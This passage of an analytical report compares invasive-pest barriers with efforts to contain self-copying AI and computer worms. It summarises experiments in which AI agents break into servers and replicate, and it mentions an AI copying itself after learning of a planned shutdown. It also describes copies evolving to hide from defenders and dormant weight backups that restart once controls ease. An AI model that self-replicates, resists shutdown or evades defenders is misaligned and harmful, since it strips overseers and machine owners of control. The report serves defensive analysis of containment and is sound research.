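new colonies. If *R* is below 1, each colony that the main infestation founds leads to a total of 1/(1 − *R*) colonies, counting itself. If *R* is above 1, the number of colonies keeps growing even if the main infestation sends out no more.

Suppose each colony founds 0.3 new ones a year. If crews remove colonies after two years, *R* is 0.6 and each original colony leads to 2.5 in total, counting itself. If they take three years, *R* is 0.9 and the total is 10. If they take four years, *R* is 1.2 and the barrier fails. A short delay in detection can therefore cause a working program to fail.

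The table compares four species on the features that matter most.

| Species | Finding sparse populations | Speed | Main cause of long jumps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald ash borer | Difficult, because larvae live under bark | Throughout Wisconsin within 17 years of its discovery there | People moving firewood and young trees | Federal quarantine ended in 2021 |
| Spotted lanternfly | Adults are conspicuous, but there is no lure as strong as the spongy moth's | About 400 km from Pennsylvania to Massachusetts in seven years | Vehicles, trains and freight | Still spreading |
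| New World screwworm | Fairly easy in livestock that owners inspect, difficult in wildlife | About 3,000 km between 2023 and 2025 | People moving infested animals | Barrier held for more than 15 years, then failed |
| Spruce budworm | Fairly easy, using branch samples | Outbreaks build over several years | Moths flying in from other outbreaks | Early treatment has kept numbers low in New Brunswick |

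#### Emerald ash borer

The emerald ash borer is an Asian beetle whose larvae feed beneath the bark of ash trees and eventually kill them. It had probably been in Michigan for about a decade when people identified it there in 2002. An infested tree can look healthy for years, and researchers have found no lure that works nearly as well as the spongy moth's scent. Colonies therefore had years to found others before anybody could remove them, so *T* in the formula is large.

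In 2008, Tobin reported interest in a program like Slow the Spread for the emerald ash borer. The federal government ended its borer quarantine in January 2021 because it had failed to stop the beetle, and shifted its efforts toward releasing parasitic wasps that attack it. Hillstrom reported in May 2025 that the borer was in all 72 Wisconsin counties, 17 years after it was discovered in the state. The spongy moth quarantine covered only 54 of those counties by then, although it had begun a decade before the borer arrived.

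#### Spotted lanternfly

The spotted lanternfly, a sap-feeding insect from Asia, turned up in Pennsylvania in 2014. Females lay eggs on many hard surfaces, including vehicles, rail cars, stone and pallets, and adults can also cling to vehicles. By 2021 it had established itself in Massachusetts.

Vehicles also carry spongy moth eggs, so spread by vehicle does not by itself make a barrier impossible. But agencies have no lure for the spotted lanternfly as good as the one for the moth, so they rely heavily on inspections and reports from residents. In September 2026, Massachusetts officials were still asking the public to help limit the lanternfly's spread, according to CBS News' *How to stop spread of invasive spotted lanternfly in Massachusetts*. Checking vehicles and freight as they leave infested areas may achieve more than searching the land ahead of the invasion.

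#### New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of livestock, wild animals and sometimes people. Aircraft drop huge numbers of male flies that radiation has made sterile. A female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. The United States and its partners cleared the fly from North and Central America this way. By 2006 they had cleared Panama. They then held the fly back with a permanent barrier of sterile flies near the Colombian border.

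Releasing sterile males creates an artificial Allee threshold, a density below which the population shrinks. Suppose there are *N* wild males and *S* sterile males per square kilometer, and the wild population would grow by a factor of *g* each generation without treatment. If females choose at random, a share *N*/(*N* + *S*) of them mate with fertile males. The population is then multiplied by *gN*/(*N* + *S*) each generation, so it shrinks when *N* is below *S*/(*g* − 1).

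In an invented example, *g* is 5 and crews maintain 1,000 sterile males per square kilometer, so the threshold is 250 wild males. The table shows one population that starts below the threshold and one that starts above it.

| Generation | Wild males, starting at 200 | Wild males, starting at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 300 |
| 1 | 167 | 346 |
| 2 | 119 | 445 |
| 3 | 63 | 685 |
| 4 | 19 | 1,393 |

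A barrier like this can work for years and then fail suddenly. A rise in arrivals makes little difference until it pushes the population over the threshold, after which the same number of sterile flies has less effect with each generation. Panama had averaged about 25 cases a year, but in 2023 it had more than 6,500. US officials have pointed to new farms in the barrier area and more cattle moving through it. Both would have given the fly more hosts, and infested cattle could also have carried it past the barrier.

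The screwworm spread north through Central America and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. In September 2025 officials found a case in the northern state of Nuevo León, about 110 km from the US border. By then the fly had advanced roughly 3,000 km in less than three years, which suggests people were moving infested animals. The warning sign was a rise in cases above the usual handful. The appropriate response was to release many more sterile flies immediately and control the movement of livestock.

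#### Spruce budworm

The spruce budworm differs from the other three because it is native to North America. Its caterpillars eat the needles of spruce and fir. Predators, disease and weather usually keep it scarce, but from time to time the population grows beyond their control and an outbreak begins. Early treatment aims to find places where the population is building and reduce it before that happens. Nobody is trying to eradicate the budworm or hold it behind a line.

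During the budworm outbreak of the 1970s, Maine sprayed insecticide to keep valuable trees alive once caterpillars were abundant, according to Bangor Daily News (2025). New Brunswick began testing early treatment in 2014. Crews there count the larvae wintering on cut branches and treat the hot spots the following spring. David MacLean and colleagues reported in 2019 that after five years and about 420,000 hectares of treatment, budworm numbers in northern New Brunswick had stayed well below those in neighboring Quebec. Quebec's outbreak had begun earlier, so the comparison is imperfect.

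The Maine Forest Service's *Spruce Budworm in Maine* explains that the state chose the same strategy because it had succeeded in New Brunswick. In 2024, surveyors in Maine saw damage from the air on about 1,400 hectares. Branch samples, taken while there was still time for treatment, indicated that budworm populations were building on roughly 121,000 hectares, nearly 90 times the area of visible damage.

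Unlike female spongy moths in North America, budworm females can fly long distances, so new egg-laying moths can reach a cleared area in a single summer. *Maine's new strategy to stop another insect disaster in the North Woods* (Valigra, 2026) describes the state's approach as a test against budworms invading from Quebec. Crews may have to repeat the work for as long as that outbreak lasts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Sen. Collins Announces Release of $10 million Secured for Spruce Budworm Mitigation* reports that Maine received $10 million for this in 2026, on top of $14 million from Congress in 2024. The 2026 sum alone is more than twice that year's grant to the foundation that coordinates spongy moth work in 11 states.

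### Conditions for a lasting barrier

The barriers that held for many years had several things in common, and each failure involved the loss or absence of at least one of them:

- **Early detection.** Crews find most colonies before those colonies found others. Scent traps make this possible for the spongy moth. Managers of the 1923–1941 barrier had no comparable tool, and neither did those who tried to contain the ash borer.
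- **A threshold that helps the crews.** Small populations die out or stay small once treatment has reduced them.
- **A manageable number of arrivals.** The barrier can cope with an unusually bad year as well as an average one. Panama's barrier lost this margin in 2023.
- **Money before the season starts.** An annual budget that arrives in May can pay for mating disruption but not for Btk. A reserve of about $4 million would cover a year of the spongy moth program's trapping and data management if a grant came late.
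- **Coordination along the whole barrier.** One organization can move money and crews to the weakest stretch, wherever the state or national borders are.

The first two conditions depend mostly on the species and the available technology, so an agency should check them before it starts. The other three can change from year to year and need constant attention.

Barriers also differ in how hard it is to recover when they fail. The spongy moth spreads slowly enough for crews to recover from a bad year, and the program met its goal again after the surge of 2008. The screwworm barrier was cheap to maintain because Panama is narrow. The land widens to the north, so the same supply of sterile flies has to cover a much longer front there. An agency that relies on a narrow barrier should therefore keep enough spare capacity to fight the invader on the wider land behind it.

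## What is known about self-copying AI and about containing computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Worms have spread across the internet since 1988, and defenders have often tried to contain them. An AI that copied itself would also be a worm, but it could work out how to use an unfamiliar machine instead of following a fixed script. Researchers have begun to build and test such systems in laboratories.

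### What self-copying AI needs

At the center of a modern AI system is a model, a large file of numbers called weights that its developer sets by training. Around the model is agent software, which lets it run commands on a computer. To spread, the system needs four things:

- access to other machines, which somebody gives it or which it takes
- enough memory and processing power on those machines to run the model
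- a way to keep running there for a long time
- the means to copy again, so each copy needs the agent software, the instructions and a model to run

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a similar list. Black, Stickland and colleagues built it in 2025 and found that five leading models of the time did not pose a credible threat of replicating but could already do many of the component tasks.

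The last item on the list distinguishes a single copy from a population. As with satellite colonies, the number of copies keeps growing only if each copy, before someone removes it, makes more than one lasting copy on average.

How easily an agent can copy itself, and how easily it can be stopped, also depends on where its model runs. The most capable models need data centers, and only the companies that own the models hold the weights. An agent that queries such a model can copy itself easily because it has to move only its own software. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on this risk, describes agents that consist of a few text files and free software. But these agents stop working if the company closes their accounts or shuts down the model.

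An AI that copies its own weights to each new machine has no such weak point. It can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But the weights take up far more space than a few text files, and each machine needs enough computing power to run them, so fewer machines can host this kind of AI.

Some designs fall between the two. In an experimental worm that researchers described in June 2026, copies on weak devices sent queries to models running on infected machines with powerful chips. Cleaning one of the powerful machines would leave the devices that relied on it without a model, but the rest of the worm could carry on.

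### Copying onto an accessible machine

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. They gave each system ten attempts and counted a success when a separate copy was running on the target device and answering questions. They chose mainly open-weight models, because a copy that relied on a company's server would stop when the company shut that server down.

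The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. A 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer.

The AI already had access to the target device, so the test left out the hardest part of spreading. The devices were simulated machines on a single physical server, with basic software installed in advance. The copies had everything they needed to copy themselves again, but a trial counted as a success whether or not they did.

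### Breaking in and copying again

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the break-in and a second generation of copies. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told each model to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of itself. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on its own servers, so those models installed a copy of Qwen instead. The table excludes runs where the model refused the task.

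| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |

Gaining access was easier than installing the copy. The improvement between versions of Claude was mostly in installation and took only nine months.

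The researchers then tested whether copies could make copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it a single instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the copy to India.

A chain that works once is still far from a growing population. If a third of attempts succeed, each copy needs about three attempts to replace itself. In a separate series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. At the last two rates, each copy would need 11 to 17 attempts.

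Lack of time would probably not prevent this, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organizations to detect an intrusion. Finding enough suitable machines would be harder. Even the smaller Qwen models ran on a data-center chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and few servers reachable from the internet have one.

Air and colleagues think finding machines that are both powerful and vulnerable is likely to be the main bottleneck in practice. The experiment did not test that search, because the instructions named the target. Each server also had one simple flaw and none of the firewalls or monitoring that a real company would use.

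### The experimental worm of June 2026

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They released an AI worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated the experiment 15 times.

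On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The model was open-weight and ran on a single data-center chip.

A single attempt was less reliable than these totals suggest. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that the worm found a weakness about 80 percent of the time, exploited it 53 percent of the time and then copied itself 88 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37 percent. The worm reached more of the network than that because different copies tried the same machine again. If two attempts are independent, at least one succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

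Guan and colleagues' worm also weakens a standard defense, which is to repair software flaws. Ordinary worms rely on a fixed set of flaws, so repairing those flaws stops them. This worm could read published warnings, which let it use three flaws that became public only after developers had finished training its model. Repairing one flaw would therefore leave the worm able to look for others.

But the researchers had put known weaknesses on every machine, so the results do not show how far the worm would spread on a well-maintained network. They also deliberately gave it no way to hide and built in limits on its spread, so the experiment provides little evidence of how soon defenders would notice a real worm of this kind or how many copies they could remove.

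In 2017, the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies the main bottleneck to spreading on that scale as finding flaws in widely used software that give an attacker extensive control without any action by the user. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to find and use such flaws, the study estimates that worms could plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year.

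Defenders can use the same abilities. In an interview for *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026), David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the experiment, called it a "wake-up call" but added that AI can also help repair the weaknesses it finds. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to do this.

### Anthropic's October warning

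The scarcity of powerful machines would matter less if self-copying AI could run on cheap household devices. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic warned that this may be only months away. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that a population of small models would double every few days, and they expect it to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point of control.

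The warning rests on several separate experiments. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and none of which could hold the model alone. The model ran, but slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes. In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

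The test of spreading used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is larger than the models that worry Anthropic. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

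Small models also improved when earlier copies left them notes. Their success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. An AI population could therefore get better at spreading without anyone changing the model.

The researchers had switched off the login protection on the target machines, and Saxton reports that they therefore call their results an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, went further and wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs and that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread.

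Kurtzer's objections are good reasons not to treat the trials as evidence of what small models can do on real household devices today. They matter less for the forecast, which extrapolates from the past improvement of small models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 in these simplified tests by the end of 2026, with actual replicators possible soon after. The forecast could be wrong if the trend slows or if real devices are much harder to enter than the simulated ones.

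Anthropic advises making devices harder to infect, but also preparing for the possibility that eradication fails and replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

No public report up to early December 2026 documents a self-sustaining population of AI copies outside a laboratory. Anthropic's researchers wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Palisade chain crossed real data centers on three continents, but Palisade's researchers had rented every machine and set up the servers for the AI to attack.

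Somebody could release such a population deliberately, or an AI could start one by copying itself unprompted. Most of the experiments measured only whether an AI can copy itself when told to. Pan and colleagues reported cases in which an AI copied itself without explicit instructions after learning that people planned to shut it down, but they had set up that situation for the test. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although success on replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

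AI systems have acted outside their test environments by accident. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. It found four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, and no others as severe. This is reassuring about Anthropic's models, but the search could not cover open-weight models that other people run on their own machines.

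A small population could also exist unnoticed. Moving and running a large model leaves visible traces, but companies that use AI leave similar ones in their ordinary work. If a population doubled every three days, it would take a month to grow from one device to about 1,000 and two months to reach a million. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against a large population than against a small, recent one.

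### How fast and how widely filtering must act

Researchers have worked out how quickly defenders need to respond to ordinary worms. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm like Code Red, which infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours in July 2001. They compared two defenses, address blacklisting and content filtering. With blacklisting, networks block all traffic from computers that defenders have identified as infected. With filtering, they block traffic that matches the worm's data, whichever computer sends it.

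To keep the worm below 1 percent of vulnerable computers for a day, blacklisting had to take effect within about 20 minutes and content filtering within about two hours.

A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses belong to vulnerable computers, and each infected computer tries ten random addresses a second. It finds a new vulnerable computer about every 20 minutes. If defenders take longer than that to block each infected computer, it infects more than one other computer on average, and the outbreak grows.

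A content filter blocks every copy at once, so it only has to be ready while the outbreak is still small. Starting from one machine, this worm would infect about 420 computers in two hours, or 0.1 percent of those vulnerable.

Filters also have to cover almost the whole internet. The table extends the calculation to filters that start after two hours and block a random share of the worm's attempts to spread.

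| Share of attempts blocked | Vulnerable computers infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 80% | nearly all |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

Blocking 90 percent of attempts cuts the growth rate to a tenth, but the worm can still multiply for 22 hours. Moore and colleagues likewise concluded that defenders would need to filter nearly all the paths across the internet automatically within minutes. They doubted that the technology and the cooperation between networks were good enough.

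Faster worms leave even less time. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The small-device AI that Anthropic describes would spread far more slowly. If it doubled every three days, defenders could take up to about four days to remove each infected device and still shrink the population. But they would have to find the devices and get them cleaned, and the campaign against Conficker fell short on this.

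### Conficker

The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It infected millions of machines, each of which regularly checked a list of web addresses for instructions from its creators. The list changed every day and, in the early versions, contained 250 addresses.

Defenders worked out how the worm generated its lists, so they could predict the addresses. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organizations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group and began registering or blocking the addresses before the worm's authors could use them. Infected machines then contacted the defenders' servers instead, which let the defenders count them. In 2009 the worm's authors released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other internet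 domains, so the group had to persuade registries around the world to help.

The worm's authors kept some control. The later version could also pass instructions directly from one infected machine to another, and in April 2009 they used this route to install spam software and fake antivirus programs on some of the machines. But they never used most of the network for a large attack and eventually abandoned it.

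*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records from the defenders' servers to track the infection in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the defenders took over the addresses. The infection declined more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old system where many of the infections were found.

Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect on Conficker. Differences between countries had more to do with their general level of technology and how much unlicensed software people used. Unlicensed copies of Windows may have missed security updates. Many owners also had little reason to act, because a worm without instructions caused them no obvious trouble.

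Defenders contained the Conficker worm without eradicating it. They limited its creators' ability to use infected machines, but they did not confine the worm to one part of the internet, and infected machines could still infect others. The working group's own review counted limiting the creators' control as the group's greatest success and failing to clean the machines as its greatest failure. The defenders had to continue their work because the creators could have regained control of the remaining machines through any address that the group failed to register or block.

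## Whether slowing without eradicating could work on self-copying AI

The campaign against Conficker worked by cutting the worm off from its creators. A self-copying AI might need no instructions from outside, so defenders would have to limit the copies directly. The spongy moth program is a possible model because it slows the spread of a population nobody expects to eliminate, but very few writers have applied invasive-species control to AI.

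The closest attempt is *Python Hunting* (2025), a law review article that uses Florida's laws on the Burmese pythons invading the Everglades as a model for dealing with abandoned machines run by AI, such as delivery robots and driverless taxis. Stone and Stone suggest licensing and tagging the machines, punishing people who release them, building in off switches and paying bounties for their removal. These measures fit self-copying software poorly, because an abandoned robot does not multiply and a tag on the original would not show where the copies are. Stone and Stone also concede that Florida seems to be losing to the pythons.

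Other writers draw on medicine, war and evolutionary biology, but no published work appears to test the moth program's methods against self-copying AI. Most of the verdicts in the table are therefore inferences.

| What slowing an invasion relies on | Nearest digital counterpart | Does it hold? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front to patrol | The machines able to run the model | Only for AI that needs data-center chips | Published facts about chips, inference about patrols |
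| A lure that reveals small colonies | Decoy computers | Partly | Inference |
| A minimum viable size | Shared equipment or income | Only in some designs | Inference |
| Growth slower than the search cycle | Removal before a copy makes another | Not at typical detection times | Calculation from published figures |
| An invader that does not react | Software with fixed behavior | No | Published arguments and one experiment |
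| Limited reseeding | Few new releases or hidden backups | Doubtful | Published model, inference about sources |
| A payer who stays | Owners, cloud companies, governments | Partly | Published arguments, inference about owners |

### A front, a lure and a minimum size

Moth crews can concentrate on a strip about 100 km wide because most new colonies start there. A copy of an AI can attack a machine on another continent as easily as a nearby one, so defenders have no equivalent strip on the internet to concentrate on. A company can divide its own network into sections and watch the connections between them, but this protects only that company.

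Defenders might instead patrol the places where an AI can run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. Barnett wants to track chips to prevent dangerous training, but the same concentration would help against a self-copying AI that needs those chips. Defenders would have a limited number of places to search and could find out who runs them.

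This advantage shrinks as smaller machines can run capable models. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running it takes only a few. Smuggled chips also don't appear in the records defenders would use to find them. If an AI can run on household devices, as Anthropic's researchers fear, its habitat is too large and scattered to patrol.

The moth's scent is a good lure because it is cheap, attracts one species and works where moths are scarce. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use, new model-serving software and network scanning as signs of a self-copying AI, but the first three are also routine in companies that use AI. A decoy computer is closer to a scent trap. It has no ordinary users, so almost any attempt to break into it is suspicious.

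A simple calculation shows how many decoys defenders would need. Let *d* be the share of attacks that land on decoys, and *s* the share of attacks on real machines that produce a new copy. Suppose defenders trace and remove each copy as soon as it attacks a decoy. Before that happens, it attacks an average of (1 − *d*)/*d* real machines and leaves *s*(1 − *d*)/*d* new copies. That number is below 1 when

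*d* > *s*/(1 + *s*)

If a third of attacks succeed, decoys have to attract more than a quarter of all attacks. If better maintenance cuts the success rate to one in 100, about 1 percent is enough. Decoys and ordinary repairs therefore strengthen each other. Copying speed doesn't affect these thresholds, because a copy that attacks twice as often also reaches a decoy twice as soon. But the calculation assumes that the AI cannot recognize a decoy and that defenders can trace every attack to its source, and a capable AI might make both assumptions false.

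Most designs of self-copying AI would have no Allee threshold, the minimum size a population needs to sustain itself, because one copy can make another by itself, whereas a female moth needs a male. An AI that has to pay for its computing power might be an exception. In an invented example, a chip costs $36 a day to rent and can run 20 agents, each of which earns $3 a day online. The group needs 12 agents to cover the rent. If defenders reduce it from 20 agents to eight, it earns only $24 a day and loses the chip once its savings run out, even if nobody finds the remaining eight.

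An AI that steals its computing power doesn't have to pay for it, and Guan and colleagues stress that their experimental worm could therefore add machines at no cost to the attacker. Agents on weak devices could still depend on a few powerful machines. Those machines would be better targets for defenders, but the dependence wouldn't create a threshold for the whole population.

Moth crews can reduce a colony below a threshold size and let it die out. Most self-copying AI has no such threshold, so defenders would have to remove every copy in a cluster themselves. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026), an economic model of invasions that cross borders, finds that knowing about an Allee effect, which can create this kind of threshold, can change a manager's goal from containment to feasible eradication.

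### How quickly defenders must remove copies

As with satellite colonies, the population shrinks only if each installation leaves fewer than one successor before defenders remove it. With *b* new copies a day and removal after an average of *T* days, that means

*bT* < 1

If each installation makes one new copy every 10 hours, *b* is 2.4 per day, so defenders have to remove each one within 10 hours on average. Spongy moth crews have far longer because the moth has a yearly life cycle.

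Defenders currently take much longer than 10 hours to detect human intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the security company Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Intruders had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days in espionage cases, and one hidden program lasted nearly 400 days. The table shows how many successors an installation would leave if defenders took that long to remove it.

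| One new copy every | Removed after 1 day | Removed after 14 days | Removed after 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 24 | 336 | 2,928 |
| 10 hours | 2.4 | 34 | 293 |
| 4.3 days | 0.2 | 3.3 | 28 |
| 30 days | 0.03 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

In the chain that Air and colleagues ran, each copy took roughly an hour, but the AI did not have to search for targets. If each AI makes one copy every 4.3 days on average, the population doubles every three days, in line with Anthropic's warning about small devices.

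Guan and colleagues' worm faced no active defenders. The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line and then slowed, reaching about 20 in a week. That is about one new copy every four days for each copy running at the time. Growth slowed partly because the worm was running out of easy targets on its small test network, a limit that would take much longer to matter on the internet.

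A rapidly spreading AI might be easier to notice than a patient spy, so the Mandiant figures could be too pessimistic. But defenders who detect an intrusion may still not understand what it is or be able to remove it. In a crisis exercise about spreading AI agents, designed by the American policy research organization RAND, players learned what was behind a cyberattack about a week later in game time. That delay was part of an invented scenario, but it is plausible. A population that doubles every three days would grow about fivefold in a week.

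Fast removal in most places is also not enough, because the rule depends on how long copies last on average. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days. Defenders remove 95 percent of copies after one day, but the other 5 percent last 400 days on machines that nobody checks. Copies then last 21 days on average, and each leaves an average of 2.1 successors. A few unchecked machines can therefore offset fast removal everywhere else, as can moth colonies on land that crews cannot enter.

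Defenders can also misjudge an outbreak that spreads across different kinds of machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models a compromise that passes between two types of AI agent and can keep spreading even when neither type would sustain it alone. In an invented example, each infected server leads, on average, to 0.5 infected servers and two infected household devices in the next generation, and each infected device leads to 0.2 servers and 0.5 devices. The outbreak would eventually grow by about 13 percent per generation, but defenders who counted only server-to-server infections would expect it to die out.

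The same paper includes a better-defended case in which agents cannot freely exchange messages, imported files go into quarantine and responders act faster. With its illustrative numbers, each generation is eventually 38 percent as large as the last. Defenders can take all of these measures without knowing where every copy is.

If defenders cannot get *bT* below 1, removing copies still slows the population's growth. A population that would double every three days doubles every 4.3 days if defenders remove copies after an average of 14 days. Starting from one copy, it would reach a million after 87 days instead of 60. Four extra weeks could be valuable in an emergency, but the moth program has slowed the moth's spread for more than two decades.

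### Copies that adapt

A self-copying AI might study its defenders and adapt, whereas the spongy moth does not change its behavior when crews hang traps. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares rogue AI agents with bacteria, which can become resistant if treatment is too weak, and warns that weak defenses could likewise train the agents to get past stronger ones. Because bacteria cannot plan ahead, the paper also compares the agents with insurgents. Guan and colleagues saw an early form of adaptation when their worm occasionally rewrote its own code to get around security controls.

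Copies can become harder to control without planning to. If they differ in how well they hide and pass those differences on, the ones that defenders miss will make up a growing share of the population. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this to antibiotics and chemotherapy, which can kill susceptible cells and leave resistant ones to multiply.

In an invented example, 1,000 ordinary copies each leave 0.8 successors on average, and ten better-hidden copies each leave 1.2. The total falls from 1,010 to about 160 over 12 generations, so defenders who watched only the total would think they were winning. It then rises because most of the remaining copies are the better-hidden kind. By generation 20 there are nearly 400 copies, and the population is growing by almost a fifth each generation.

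A partial campaign that frequently tries to remove copies could therefore be worse than a smaller, more thorough one. This is an inference from the biological cases. Nobody has published an experiment in which defenders repeatedly removed copies from a spreading AI population and measured whether the survivors became harder to find.

### New releases and dormant backups

A barrier also has to cope with arrivals from outside. Suppose *m* new copies appear each day in addition to those that existing copies make. If *bT* is below 1, the population settles at

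*mT*/(1 − *bT*)

If ten copies arrive each day, each installed copy makes a new one every five days, and defenders remove each copy after four days, about 200 copies are running at any time. Removing them after two days reduces the number to about 33. In both cases, defenders would contain the population without eradicating it.

The balance fails if arrivals keep increasing. Cadotte gives the example of coding agents that have permission to copy themselves for large tasks. A small share of the copies spread outside the permitted system, and defenders remove them so quickly that each leaves less than one successor on average. The number of unauthorized copies can still grow without limit if the permitted population keeps growing and producing more of them. Companies that use growing numbers of agents could supply unauthorized copies much as the moth's main infestation supplies outlying colonies.

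People could also reintroduce the AI, since anyone can download an open-weight model and release it again. Barnett says the leading open models are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive, and describes proving that every copy of a model is gone as an unsolved problem. Surviving copies can also retake machines that defenders have cleaned, as Guan and colleagues point out about their worm.

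Some copies might not be running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments relax their emergency measures. The closest biological parallel is a weed with long-lived seeds. Panetta and Cacho warned that crews fighting such a weed might have to return for many years. A dormant copy makes no new ones and produces little traffic, so both the decoys and the removal-time rule would miss it.

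### Who would keep paying

The moth program has lasted because the Forest Service and the states pay to protect land the moth has not reached. Data-center owners have a similar reason to act against a self-copying AI, because it takes computing power they could use or rent out. But someone whose television runs part of an AI may notice nothing and gain little by removing it, as happened with owners of computers infected by the Conficker worm.

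International responsibility is even less clear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere once a population was loose. Gruetzemacher also thinks that no single country could control a widely distributed population without getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

Cleaning a neglected machine mostly benefits people other than its owner, just as removing a moth colony near a state border mostly benefits the neighboring state. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* recommends cooperation between jurisdictions, along with measures to reduce new introductions and suppress local populations. The digital equivalent would be a shared fund that pays for cleaning neglected machines, wherever they are. Governments might find it easier to require manufacturers and internet providers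 to do this work, because they can reach millions of devices without waiting for each owner to act.

### The case for containment

Defenders can reduce a self-copying AI's habitat as well as its numbers. Spraying an oak forest kills moths but leaves the oaks for the next arrivals, whereas repairing a computer can remove the flaw that let the AI in. Owners can also disconnect or replace a machine. If repairs halved the rate at which copies found usable machines, defenders would have twice as long to remove each copy.

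Scarce computing power would help in the same way. An AI that can run only on powerful servers might spread slowly enough for cloud companies to keep it in check, particularly if they can see which customers are using their chips and cut off any that look suspicious.

Delay also gives defenders time to repair software, develop better detection and agree on who should act, but attackers' tools improve during the same period. A six-month delay helps if defenders use it to secure household devices, but it hurts if the only change is that models become small enough to run on those devices.

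Gruetzemacher's plan for AI that has escaped human control comes closest to the moth program's goal. It distinguishes containing the AI from removing the threat for good. Containment stops the AI from operating freely, but "survival in a contained state is permissible". The measures range from isolating particular systems to shutting down data centers and networks, and in the worst cases cutting electricity. They should cost roughly no more than the harm they prevent.

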